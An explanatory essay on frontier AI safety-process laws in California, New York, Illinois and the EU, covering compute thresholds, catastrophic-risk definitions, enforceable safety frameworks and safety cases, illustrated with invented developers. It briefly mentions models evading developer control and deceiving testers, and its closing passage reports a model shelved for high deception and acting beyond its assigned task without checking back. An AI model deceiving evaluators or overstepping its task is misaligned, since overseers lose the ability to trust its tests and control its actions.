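# Mandatory safety-process requirements for frontier AI developers and their enforcement

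## What safety-process laws require and whom they cover

Safety-process laws for frontier AI apply to the companies that train the most capable AI models. They require each company to write down how it will look for and reduce severe dangers in its models, follow that plan, publish much of it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. California and the European Union already apply such laws. New York and Illinois have enacted theirs, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent.

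In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They wrote "could" because most precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. But a compliance officer can't apply this definition, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that it was too imprecise for regulation.

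Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training instead. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold in the three American states.

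The duties fall on the developer because the risks start there, and a hospital or bank that pays for access to a model can do little about them. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training and go unnoticed, that nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and that models spread quickly through theft, copying or open release.

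### Results, technologies and processes

A safety rule can require a result, a technology or a process. A noise limit on a bar requires a result, since the owner can use any means to stay below a set decibel level at the property line. A rule that every flat must have a smoke alarm requires a technology. A rule that a food factory must list the points where contamination could get in, check them on a schedule and keep records requires a process, and the factory can break it without making anyone ill.

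Result rules need something an inspector can measure. For frontier AI, the result that matters is the absence of a catastrophe. An inspector can observe a failure only after it is too late, and experts dispute the earlier warning signs. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that it is still uncertain which properties of a model would be alarming and how to measure them. Technology rules need a safeguard that regulators trust now and will still trust in two years, which is hard to find in a field that changes its training methods every few months. A process rule needs neither. It requires the people who know most about the model to examine it and leave a written record for everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard reducing uncertainty as arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now.

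A developer can write an undemanding plan, follow it, and comply fully with the law while keeping a dangerous model on its servers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, bases its proposal for a federal law on this objection. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* accepts the state laws as necessary first steps but faults them for not guaranteeing that any company's plan is adequate. Even the strictest American check, the annual audit in Illinois, does not close this gap. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, reads the audit as procedural, meaning that the auditor establishes whether the company took the required steps but does not assess whether the model is safe. Each company also sets its own danger thresholds, so the public has no common standard for comparing companies.

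The objection seems right, but it supports setting minimum requirements for what the process must contain, as ARI proposes, more than abandoning process rules. Replacing those rules would require a measurable result or a trusted safeguard, and nobody has produced either yet.

### From proposals to statutes

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, a group with members from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed building blocks for regulation. These included a body or procedure to set safety standards, and registration and reporting so that regulators could see what was under development. To secure compliance, they considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to punish, and licences for deploying or even developing a model. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Today's statutes resemble their initial list of standards, under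 which developers would assess risk before release, bring in outside experts, use the assessment to decide whether and how to release, and keep monitoring afterwards. The statutes leave out licensing, although OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine texts.

Voluntary promises followed in May 2024, when twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments share four elements with every other text CSIS compared, binding or not: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

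California's legislature tried to go further that same year. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a later amendment added the condition that training cost at least $100 million. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued for damages if a developer's failure to do so caused such harm. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and computing providers and auditors would have had obligations too. The shutdown provision was in effect a technology rule, while the duty of care tied liability to results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York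 revived the shutdown requirement.

After his veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which was published in June 2025 with transparency as a main theme. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a much less demanding bill, also by Wiener, that brought back the process rules. In July the bill had gained a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but the final version only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used such evaluators.

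Many descriptions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are wrong because the law changed late. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computation for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's coverage test, so the $100 million threshold no longer applies.

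Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. The law goes beyond its two predecessors by making large developers pay for an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted AI systems by risk, and the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. A Code of Practice now sets out concrete steps developers can take to meet that chapter's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety and security part. Meta declined, but the Act still binds it, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

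### Catastrophic risk as a legal term

The core of each of the three state laws concerns one kind of danger. The original definition is in the California statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat it almost word for word.

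A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a stated size: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have played one of these parts in it:

- It gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
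- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere does not count. Neither do lawful federal government activities or harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

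This wording excludes some large harms. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. The cyberattack clause would seem not to cover a criminal who closely directs a model through an attack on a power company, because a human is supervising the model. New York and Illinois also exclude falls in share value from property damage, so if a model set off a stock-market crash, the lost share value alone would not meet the threshold.

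The European list of risks is wider and sets no minimum number of casualties. METR's comparison lists its four categories as the same kinds of weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, with "significant impact" as the measure of harm. CSIS adds that the EU approach covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental damage. A developer whose model could run a vast covert persuasion campaign must therefore assess that risk under the EU rules but not under California's.

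### Coverage thresholds

The table compares the four laws with two proposals that use a different test. The thresholds for the state laws come from the enacted texts. The EU threshold comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act.

| Law or proposal | Training computation | Revenue or spending | Official designation | When duties start |
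|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California | No | 1 January 2027: disclosure statement, release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection. 1 January 2028: safety framework and annual audit |
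| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | Yes, by the Commission, including below 10²⁵ | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| ARI proposal for a federal law | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | And at least $100 million on training in the past year | No | Not enacted |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample clause | None | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development | No | Not enacted |

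The state laws have two tiers. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report with each release, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a *large* frontier developer, one whose revenue is above the threshold, must also have a safety framework and provide regular summaries of risk from internal use. The main civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller companies don't face those fines if they breach their duties. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited colleges there when they do academic research.

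The state tests do not cover a business that only builds on another company's model. In New York, a company does not become a frontier developer by licensing a model, hosting it or accessing it through a programming interface, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A developer can contest this classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, under Commission guidelines described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

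The thresholds count the total number of operations used in training, so a slow computer that runs for a year can reach the same threshold as a fast one that runs for a month. CSIS mistakenly defines FLOPs as operations per second, as do Ball and Ramakrishnan, but that measures how fast a computer runs.

### Three invented developers

Alder is a large laboratory that is covered under every test in the table. It trained its newest model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, had $6 billion in revenue last year, spent $3 billion on training and sells in Europe.

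Birch is a newcomer with clever engineers. Its model has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Birch spent $20 million on training, earned $30 million, and sells the model in Europe and California. The model is as good as the one Alder released a year earlier, but California does not count Birch as a frontier developer, because it used less than a third of the threshold computation and the model's abilities are not considered. ARI's proposal would not cover Birch either, because it falls below both the computation and spending thresholds. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Birch could contest that, but it would have to argue that its model is unremarkable while telling customers that it matches the leading ones. If Birch had found another fourfold saving, training would have taken 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP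 and the EU presumption would not apply. Only a decision by the Commission could then classify the model as posing systemic risk.

Suppose instead that Birch had lightly retrained another company's freely downloadable model, which was already above 10²⁶ FLOP. The state laws count the original training run together with later modifications that "the developer" makes to an earlier model. This wording doesn't make clear whether the original company's computation counts toward Birch's total, and a careful lawyer would want guidance.

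Cedar sells nothing and has raised several billion dollars from investors. Over the past year it spent $1.2 billion training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which its staff use in-house to write code and design the next model. California defines frontier developers by the training they do, so Cedar becomes one when it starts a run of that size. It is not a large frontier developer, because it has no revenue and no rich parent company whose revenue would count. It therefore doesn't have to produce a safety framework or summaries of internal risk. It also doesn't have to publish a release report while it keeps the model in-house, because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Cedar must still report incidents, avoid misleading statements and follow the rules protecting employees who speak up. Illinois would treat it the same way, and so would New York, except that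 the RAISE Act has no such employee protections.

ARI's version covers Cedar because it tests spending instead of revenue and defines deployment to include internal use. Whether the EU AI Act covers Cedar is unsettled. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which seems to describe Cedar. But in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that AI they keep in-house is out of scope.

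Cedar is the more troubling case for the state laws because it is well funded and at the frontier, and California's legislature meant to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier". Birch looks like the kind of company lawmakers meant to leave alone, whatever its model can do.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company's characteristics, such as its yearly spending, should trigger regulation, and that the resulting duties should cover its risky activities as a whole. (Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.) They think training computation is a poor proxy and is getting worse, though they don't object to proxies in general, which are common throughout the law.

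A training-compute threshold made sense as long as bigger training runs were what made models better. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (repeated trial with rewards) to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better the longer it runs on a question, but a training threshold doesn't count that computation because it happens after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

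Efficiency gains undermine a fixed threshold in the same way, but more slowly. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could be matched with 5 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and about 6 × 10²⁴ in four, which is below even the EU threshold. The later model would be just as dangerous, but the legal duty would no longer apply. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper and companies buy more of it, so a fixed threshold can also start to cover ordinary, harmless models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

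It is also hard to decide which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation spent generating artificial training data, runs that crashed and restarted, or failed experiments. SB 53 has no express rule for these cases, but it does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Including these later stages matters because their share of training computation had risen from about 1 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, by industry estimates in 2025.

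Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law covering any model that proves dangerous would backfire, because companies could escape regulation by not finding out what their models can do. Some dangers also do not belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, an insider might sabotage the safety tests, or a hundred small models working together might do what one large model could not. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to finance, where American law regulates the bank because a failure in its procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. Drug law can start from the pill, since what a manufacturer does later does not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous.

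The objection that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit is weak, because courts and bank regulators have long experience with such manoeuvres, and there are so few frontier companies that an evasion would be conspicuous. The objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well behind the leaders is much stronger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to it. Their sample $1 billion trigger would cover Alder and Cedar but would miss Birch by a wider margin than any computation threshold in the table does.

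A spending test would cover rich companies that a revenue test misses because they have no customers, but it would still miss companies that develop capable models and spend little. Computation has one advantage over every measure of ability because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The state laws base coverage on both a model's computation and a company's revenue, and their duties extend to the company's internal governance, security and in-house use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described roughly this kind of hybrid as a possible intermediate step.

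Some thresholds are easier to change than others. The Commission can amend the European figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. ARI would have a federal regulator review the number on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. In California the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that they are covered, whether outsiders could verify this, and whether the "large" category, which Cedar falls outside, still picks out well-resourced frontier developers. On cases like Birch, the legislature stated in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

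## Writing a safety framework that can be enforced

California can already fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework, and New York and Illinois will be able to once the duties in their laws take effect. How effective the threat of a fine is depends on what the developer wrote in its framework. It is hard for anyone outside a company to show that it failed to take "appropriate" steps, and much easier to show that it released a model before finishing a test it had promised to finish first.

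Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve, and most follow roughly the same steps. The company lists the disasters its models might cause and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it must act. It tests each model against the thresholds and matches safeguards to the results. Then it decides whether to release the model or use it in-house, and it revises the framework as it learns more.

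### What each law requires at each step

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a framework must cover. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) list the same ten. Some topics, such as protecting model weights from theft and responding to incidents, support the six steps but are not steps themselves. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

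The European duties come from the Code of Practice, whose commitments appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The table's last column shows what ARI's August 2026 federal blueprint would add.

| Step | California, New York, Illinois | EU Code of Practice | ARI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the risks | The statute defines catastrophic risk | Identify risks by a structured process and write a scenario for each | Cover five domains fixed in statute; the regulator may add more |
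| Set thresholds | Describe how the company defines and assesses them | Define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached | State them as model behaviour or test results |
| Test | Describe how the company assesses models and uses third parties | Run evaluations, then model and estimate each risk | Explain the tests and why they are sufficient |
| Match safeguards | Describe how the company applies them in light of the results | Put in place safeguards that make the risk acceptable | Meet federal minimum standards |
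| Decide | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Set acceptance criteria and use them to decide whether to continue development, sale or use | Write the conditions for stopping into the framework |
| Review | At least yearly; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Update the framework and notify the AI Office | The regulator revises the minimum standards on a fixed cycle |

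Most of the duties in the American column require developers to describe their practices. SB 53 requires a developer in California to explain how it applies safeguards, but does not require it to reduce a risk it has found. Americans for Responsible Innovation made this complaint in an earlier paper, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The law's force comes from a separate duty to comply with the description once it is published.

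Each step depends on the one before. A threshold only makes sense if the company has first worked out how a disaster could happen and who would cause it. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on a scenario in which a novice, meaning someone with a basic technical background, creates a known threat. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help with this than the tools available in 2021. A company more worried about a state weapons programme needs a different threshold, and Anthropic had one for each scenario.

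The threshold for harm matters as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is 50 people or $1 billion, so a plan based only on OpenAI's definition could leave out an accident that killed 500 people, which is well above California's threshold.

Flaws in a framework are easiest to miss in its testing. A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, so a test of the public version can understate the danger. Only seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison stated that they would try to bring out a model's full abilities. Under the European code, according to METR, evaluators should have enough staff and computing power, versions of the model with few safety restrictions where security permits, and a recommended minimum of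 20 business days before release. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before release for a model at its "High" level, and during development for a model at "Critical", the level above. The distinction is sensible because a model that could carry out a serious attack by itself is dangerous even before it is released.

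### One commitment, rewritten

Suppose Alder, the fictional large laboratory, has this sentence in its framework: "If evaluations show that a model has dangerous hacking abilities, Alder will promptly apply appropriate safeguards."

Real frameworks contain similar wording. Amazon promises that when a model crosses a critical threshold, its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". xAI's framework covers thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which commits it to very little.

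Here is a version of Alder's commitment that an outsider could check. The numbers are made up.

1. A model is at Cyber Level 2 if, without human help, it takes full control of a test network in 3 or more of 20 attempts. An outside evaluator owns the network.
2. The evaluator tests a version of the model that Alder has trained not to refuse. It does so in the 30 days before Alder first gives the model to customers or to more than 100 of its own staff, and every six months afterwards. Every run counts, and the highest score decides the level.
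3. Nobody outside the testing team may use a Level 2 model until Alder's filters have blocked at least 95 percent of 1,000 attack requests written by the evaluator and unseen by Alder. If a model already in use reaches Level 2, Alder must pass the filter test within 14 days or withdraw the model.
4. The chief safety officer signs the decision to release, hold back or withdraw the model. Within 10 days Alder publishes both scores, the decision and the officer's name. Only the board can overrule the officer, in a vote that Alder also publishes.

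Suppose the model succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts on 3 March. On 20 March the filters block 930 of the 1,000 requests, and on 1 April Alder releases the model. Alder has broken its framework, because 93 percent is below the required 95, and a reporter could establish this from two published scores and a release date. Under the original sentence, Alder would reply that a filter blocking 93 percent of attacks is an appropriate safeguard, and a court might well agree.

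The clause "every run counts" is there because test results vary by chance, and a threshold is much weaker if a developer can repeat the test and keep the lowest score. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent is above the 15 percent implied by 3 in 20. In any one set of 20 attempts, it still has about a 21 percent chance of succeeding twice or less and so falling below the threshold. If Alder could run the test three times and keep the lowest score, that chance would rise to about half.

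The precise version also has drawbacks. Real company networks may change until the test network no longer resembles them, or a description of the test network may end up in the model's training data. Alder could also meet every numerical requirement and still release something its own safety staff think is dangerous. So it would be wise to keep a general duty as well, requiring the officer to hold back any model that seems to pose an unacceptable risk, whatever its scores. That duty would be hard to enforce, but the numerical requirements would still reveal clear breaches.

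### Who should write the content

SB 53 gives Alder a reason to keep the vague sentence. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework, so every number it adds is another way to get fined. The law has no corresponding penalty for a framework that commits the developer to little, so a cautious company lawyer would take the numbers out.

This is the main weakness of letting developers write their own frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, arguing that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That may be a little unfair, since the statute does require some account of thresholds, safeguards and other topics, but the account can be thin.

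There is still a good case for letting developers write their own safety plans. They know their models best, and a plan that a company wrote for its own way of working is more likely to affect what its engineers do day to day. The company can also update it as quickly as the technology changes. The legislature did not have to settle any scientific disputes before acting, because it took documents that companies were already publishing and made them binding.

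A legislature can let developers write their own frameworks and still set stricter requirements for what they contain. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have required each framework to identify the models it covers and name a corporate officer primarily responsible for compliance. The company would also have had to confirm before each release that it had implemented the framework. SB 53 requires only a description of "internal governance practices". Anthropic's proposal was more lenient on enforcement, though, because it gave companies 30 days to correct a violation.

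New York's requirement that frameworks be written "in detail" has the same effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. If companies write one framework for the whole country, New York's stricter wording will probably determine how detailed it is. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act also gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which might use it to define "in detail."

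OpenAI has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, but it kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. According to the new document, the older one may go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently. A company may have a legitimate reason for this separation, such as wanting to experiment with a policy without creating a legal duty each time. But a promise found only in the voluntary document may not be part of the framework that the state can enforce. A false public statement about managing catastrophic risk would still be unlawful, whichever document it concerned.

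#### A code drafted with industry

The EU had developers, civil society and independent experts work through several drafts of a common code. An account hosted by the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the process involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but calls the resulting safety chapter the best framework of its kind.

The strongest feature of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is that its standard rises as practice improves. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. When one laboratory develops a better test, the others will find it harder to defend the old one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter, as a minimum standard of practice, may influence expectations well beyond Europe.

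Companies helped write the rules they must follow, so the rules may neglect the needs of people who don't build AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, presented the companies' involvement as a virtue, describing the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to ASIS International. Signatories still choose their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria. The tiers must be measurable, but signatories can set them high.

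The code requires companies to disclose more to regulators than California's law does, but possibly less to the public. Signatories must give their frameworks to the European AI Office, but they must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's law requires companies to publish their frameworks and explain any redactions.

#### Minimum standards set by government

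ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for safety frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. Developers would contribute evidence for the standards, and each would still write its own framework. A developer that demonstrated a stronger safeguard could prompt the regulator to require more of all developers in the next cycle. Government examiners would check the frameworks against the standards.

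Of the three approaches, only this one directly addresses a framework that is clear and faithfully followed but too weak. It also keeps careless companies from undercutting careful ones. ARI contrasts it with current federal practice, saying the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases based on unspecified criteria. With published standards, a company would at least know what it had to do.

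The promise that standards will only rise is the difficult part. ARI allows the regulator to relax a technical requirement when safety science improves, provided the public's safety margin never shrinks. But someone then has to measure the margin under both the old and new requirements. If regulators could do that reliably, they could regulate results and would hardly need process rules. In practice, the regulator might keep an outdated requirement because it couldn't prove that the replacement was as safe. Developers also have a reason not to demonstrate costly new safeguards, since they may soon have to use them on every model.

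OpenAI prefers industry-led frontier standards, and in September 2026 it promised to work on them with other laboratories "with or without government support". A regulator could build on such standards, but without a regulator they would be as hard to enforce as any other voluntary promise.

A government can improve on SB 53 without knowing whether Alder's filters should block 95 percent of attacks or 99.9 percent. It can require Alder to choose a number, name a test and state what happens after a failure. Companies would no longer gain an advantage by being vague, because they would all face the same exposure. The regulator would also get comparable evidence that it could use to set real minimums later.

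### Principles and rules

Alder's two sentences sit near opposite ends of a spectrum that *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines for frontier AI. The spectrum runs from principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, to rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities with a specified protocol. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would help, but they leave companies less certain and cost more to enforce.

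Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles and becoming more specific over time. They said this would require regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers applied the principles, and governments to build up expertise urgently.

They stated the assumptions behind their advice. These included that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions do not hold, they wrote, relying more on rules may be better.

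By late 2026, the American states have adopted the principles but only part of the oversight. None of the three state laws gives an official the job of judging whether a framework is adequate, which Schuett and colleagues thought regulators could do well. The developer interprets the principles itself, though its incentives differ from the public's. The EU is closer to the original advice. Its AI Office receives the frameworks and has had enforcement powers since August, and the code mixes broad duties with some fairly specific ones, such as the requirement for measurable tiers.

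The right level of detail also differs from step to step, as Schuett and colleagues stressed. Rules can already cover deadlines, signatures and the publication of results, because specifying who decides and by when requires no new scientific discovery. The choice of test is less suited to a rule, since a hacking test written into a statute in 2024 would probably be useless today.

### Safety cases

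A precise framework can still rest on a bad assumption. Alder might follow all four of its clauses and still be wrong that a model below Level 2 is safe to release. A safety case is meant to make such assumptions explicit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it.

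Safety cases are familiar in nuclear power and aviation. Regulators in several industries once relied mainly on design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that companies could follow every rule without considering whether the whole system was safe. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer's argument shows otherwise.

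Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and available online to anyone with a free account. The objective is to show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 10⁻⁷, or one such event in ten million years. No amount of testing could confirm a figure like that directly, so the developer has to argue for it. In simplified form the argument goes like this:

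1. The system cannot cause serious harm even if it tries to.
2. It would need at least one of a list of dangerous abilities to do so, and the list is complete.
3. Tests show that it has none of them.
4. The tests are good enough to have found them.

The case also includes conditions for its expiry. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for extra training that uses up to a tenth of the original compute. That tenth is 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Once either allowance is used up, the developer needs a new case.

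A framework applies to the whole company, while a safety case concerns one system in one setting. The case can document that the developer followed its framework for that system, but it must also justify the framework itself, for example by explaining why models below the chosen threshold are safe enough. Most frameworks omit this explanation, and when a safety case supplies it, an outside reviewer can challenge each step. A reviewer of Alder's case might accept the test results but reject the claim that one simulated network can represent every target an attacker might choose.

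Critics in other industries say that safety cases create false confidence, since good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and say there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective. They also wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more capable systems.

That last problem has become more pressing. The sketch above works only for a model that lacks dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI has since called its original Preparedness Framework obsolete for systems able to hack autonomously. Once a model has such abilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use them to do harm, and both claims are harder to support than a claim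 that the model lacks the abilities. Test results also become less reliable if the model deceives its testers.

The state laws do not require safety cases. The nearest legal equivalent is the model report that signatories of the European code must send to the AI Office before putting a model on the EU market. According to METR, the report includes a justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable. That comes close to the central requirement of a safety case, though a justification can be much looser than a full argument that states its assumptions. Legislators who want to require full safety cases would also need reviewers who can find the weak step in an argument, and few people can do this.

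### When a promise becomes expensive

A framework can also fail because the developer changes it. Some changes are good, as OpenAI's obsolete framework shows, and a law that banned changes would discourage companies from making promises at all. The state laws therefore allow changes but require the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

That lets a developer revise its framework quietly. The developer is the first to judge which changes are material, and the public may learn of a change only after it takes effect. More importantly, much of what matters may never appear in the framework. If Alder promised only to run "internal cyber evaluations", it could switch to an easier test without changing the published text. If the framework named the test and its version, switching would require a visible amendment.

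A company can also withdraw a promise openly. METR's December 2025 comparison listed Anthropic among eight companies whose policies set conditions for halting development, and among nine whose policies set conditions for halting deployment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

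OpenAI had given itself a similar exception a year earlier. Under its updated framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a provision that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic has a serious argument for removing its commitment to stop, since one company's pause might achieve little if its competitors trained equally dangerous models a few months later. Openly removing a promise is also better than keeping it on the website with no intention of honouring it. But the competition Anthropic faced in 2026 was foreseeable. A commitment to stop matters only when a company has strong reasons to continue, and people who relied on this one learned that Anthropic would drop it under the pressure it was meant to withstand.

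SB 53 was already in force in February, but it would not have prevented such a change. A developer that removes a pause commitment from its statutory framework only has to publish the new text and a justification. ARI's blueprint would require every framework to include conditions for stopping, and a developer would have to halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. Anthropic's own reasoning supports a rule of this kind. If the problem with pausing is that rivals continue, a rule that binds them too removes much of the problem, at least among companies subject to the law.

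On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

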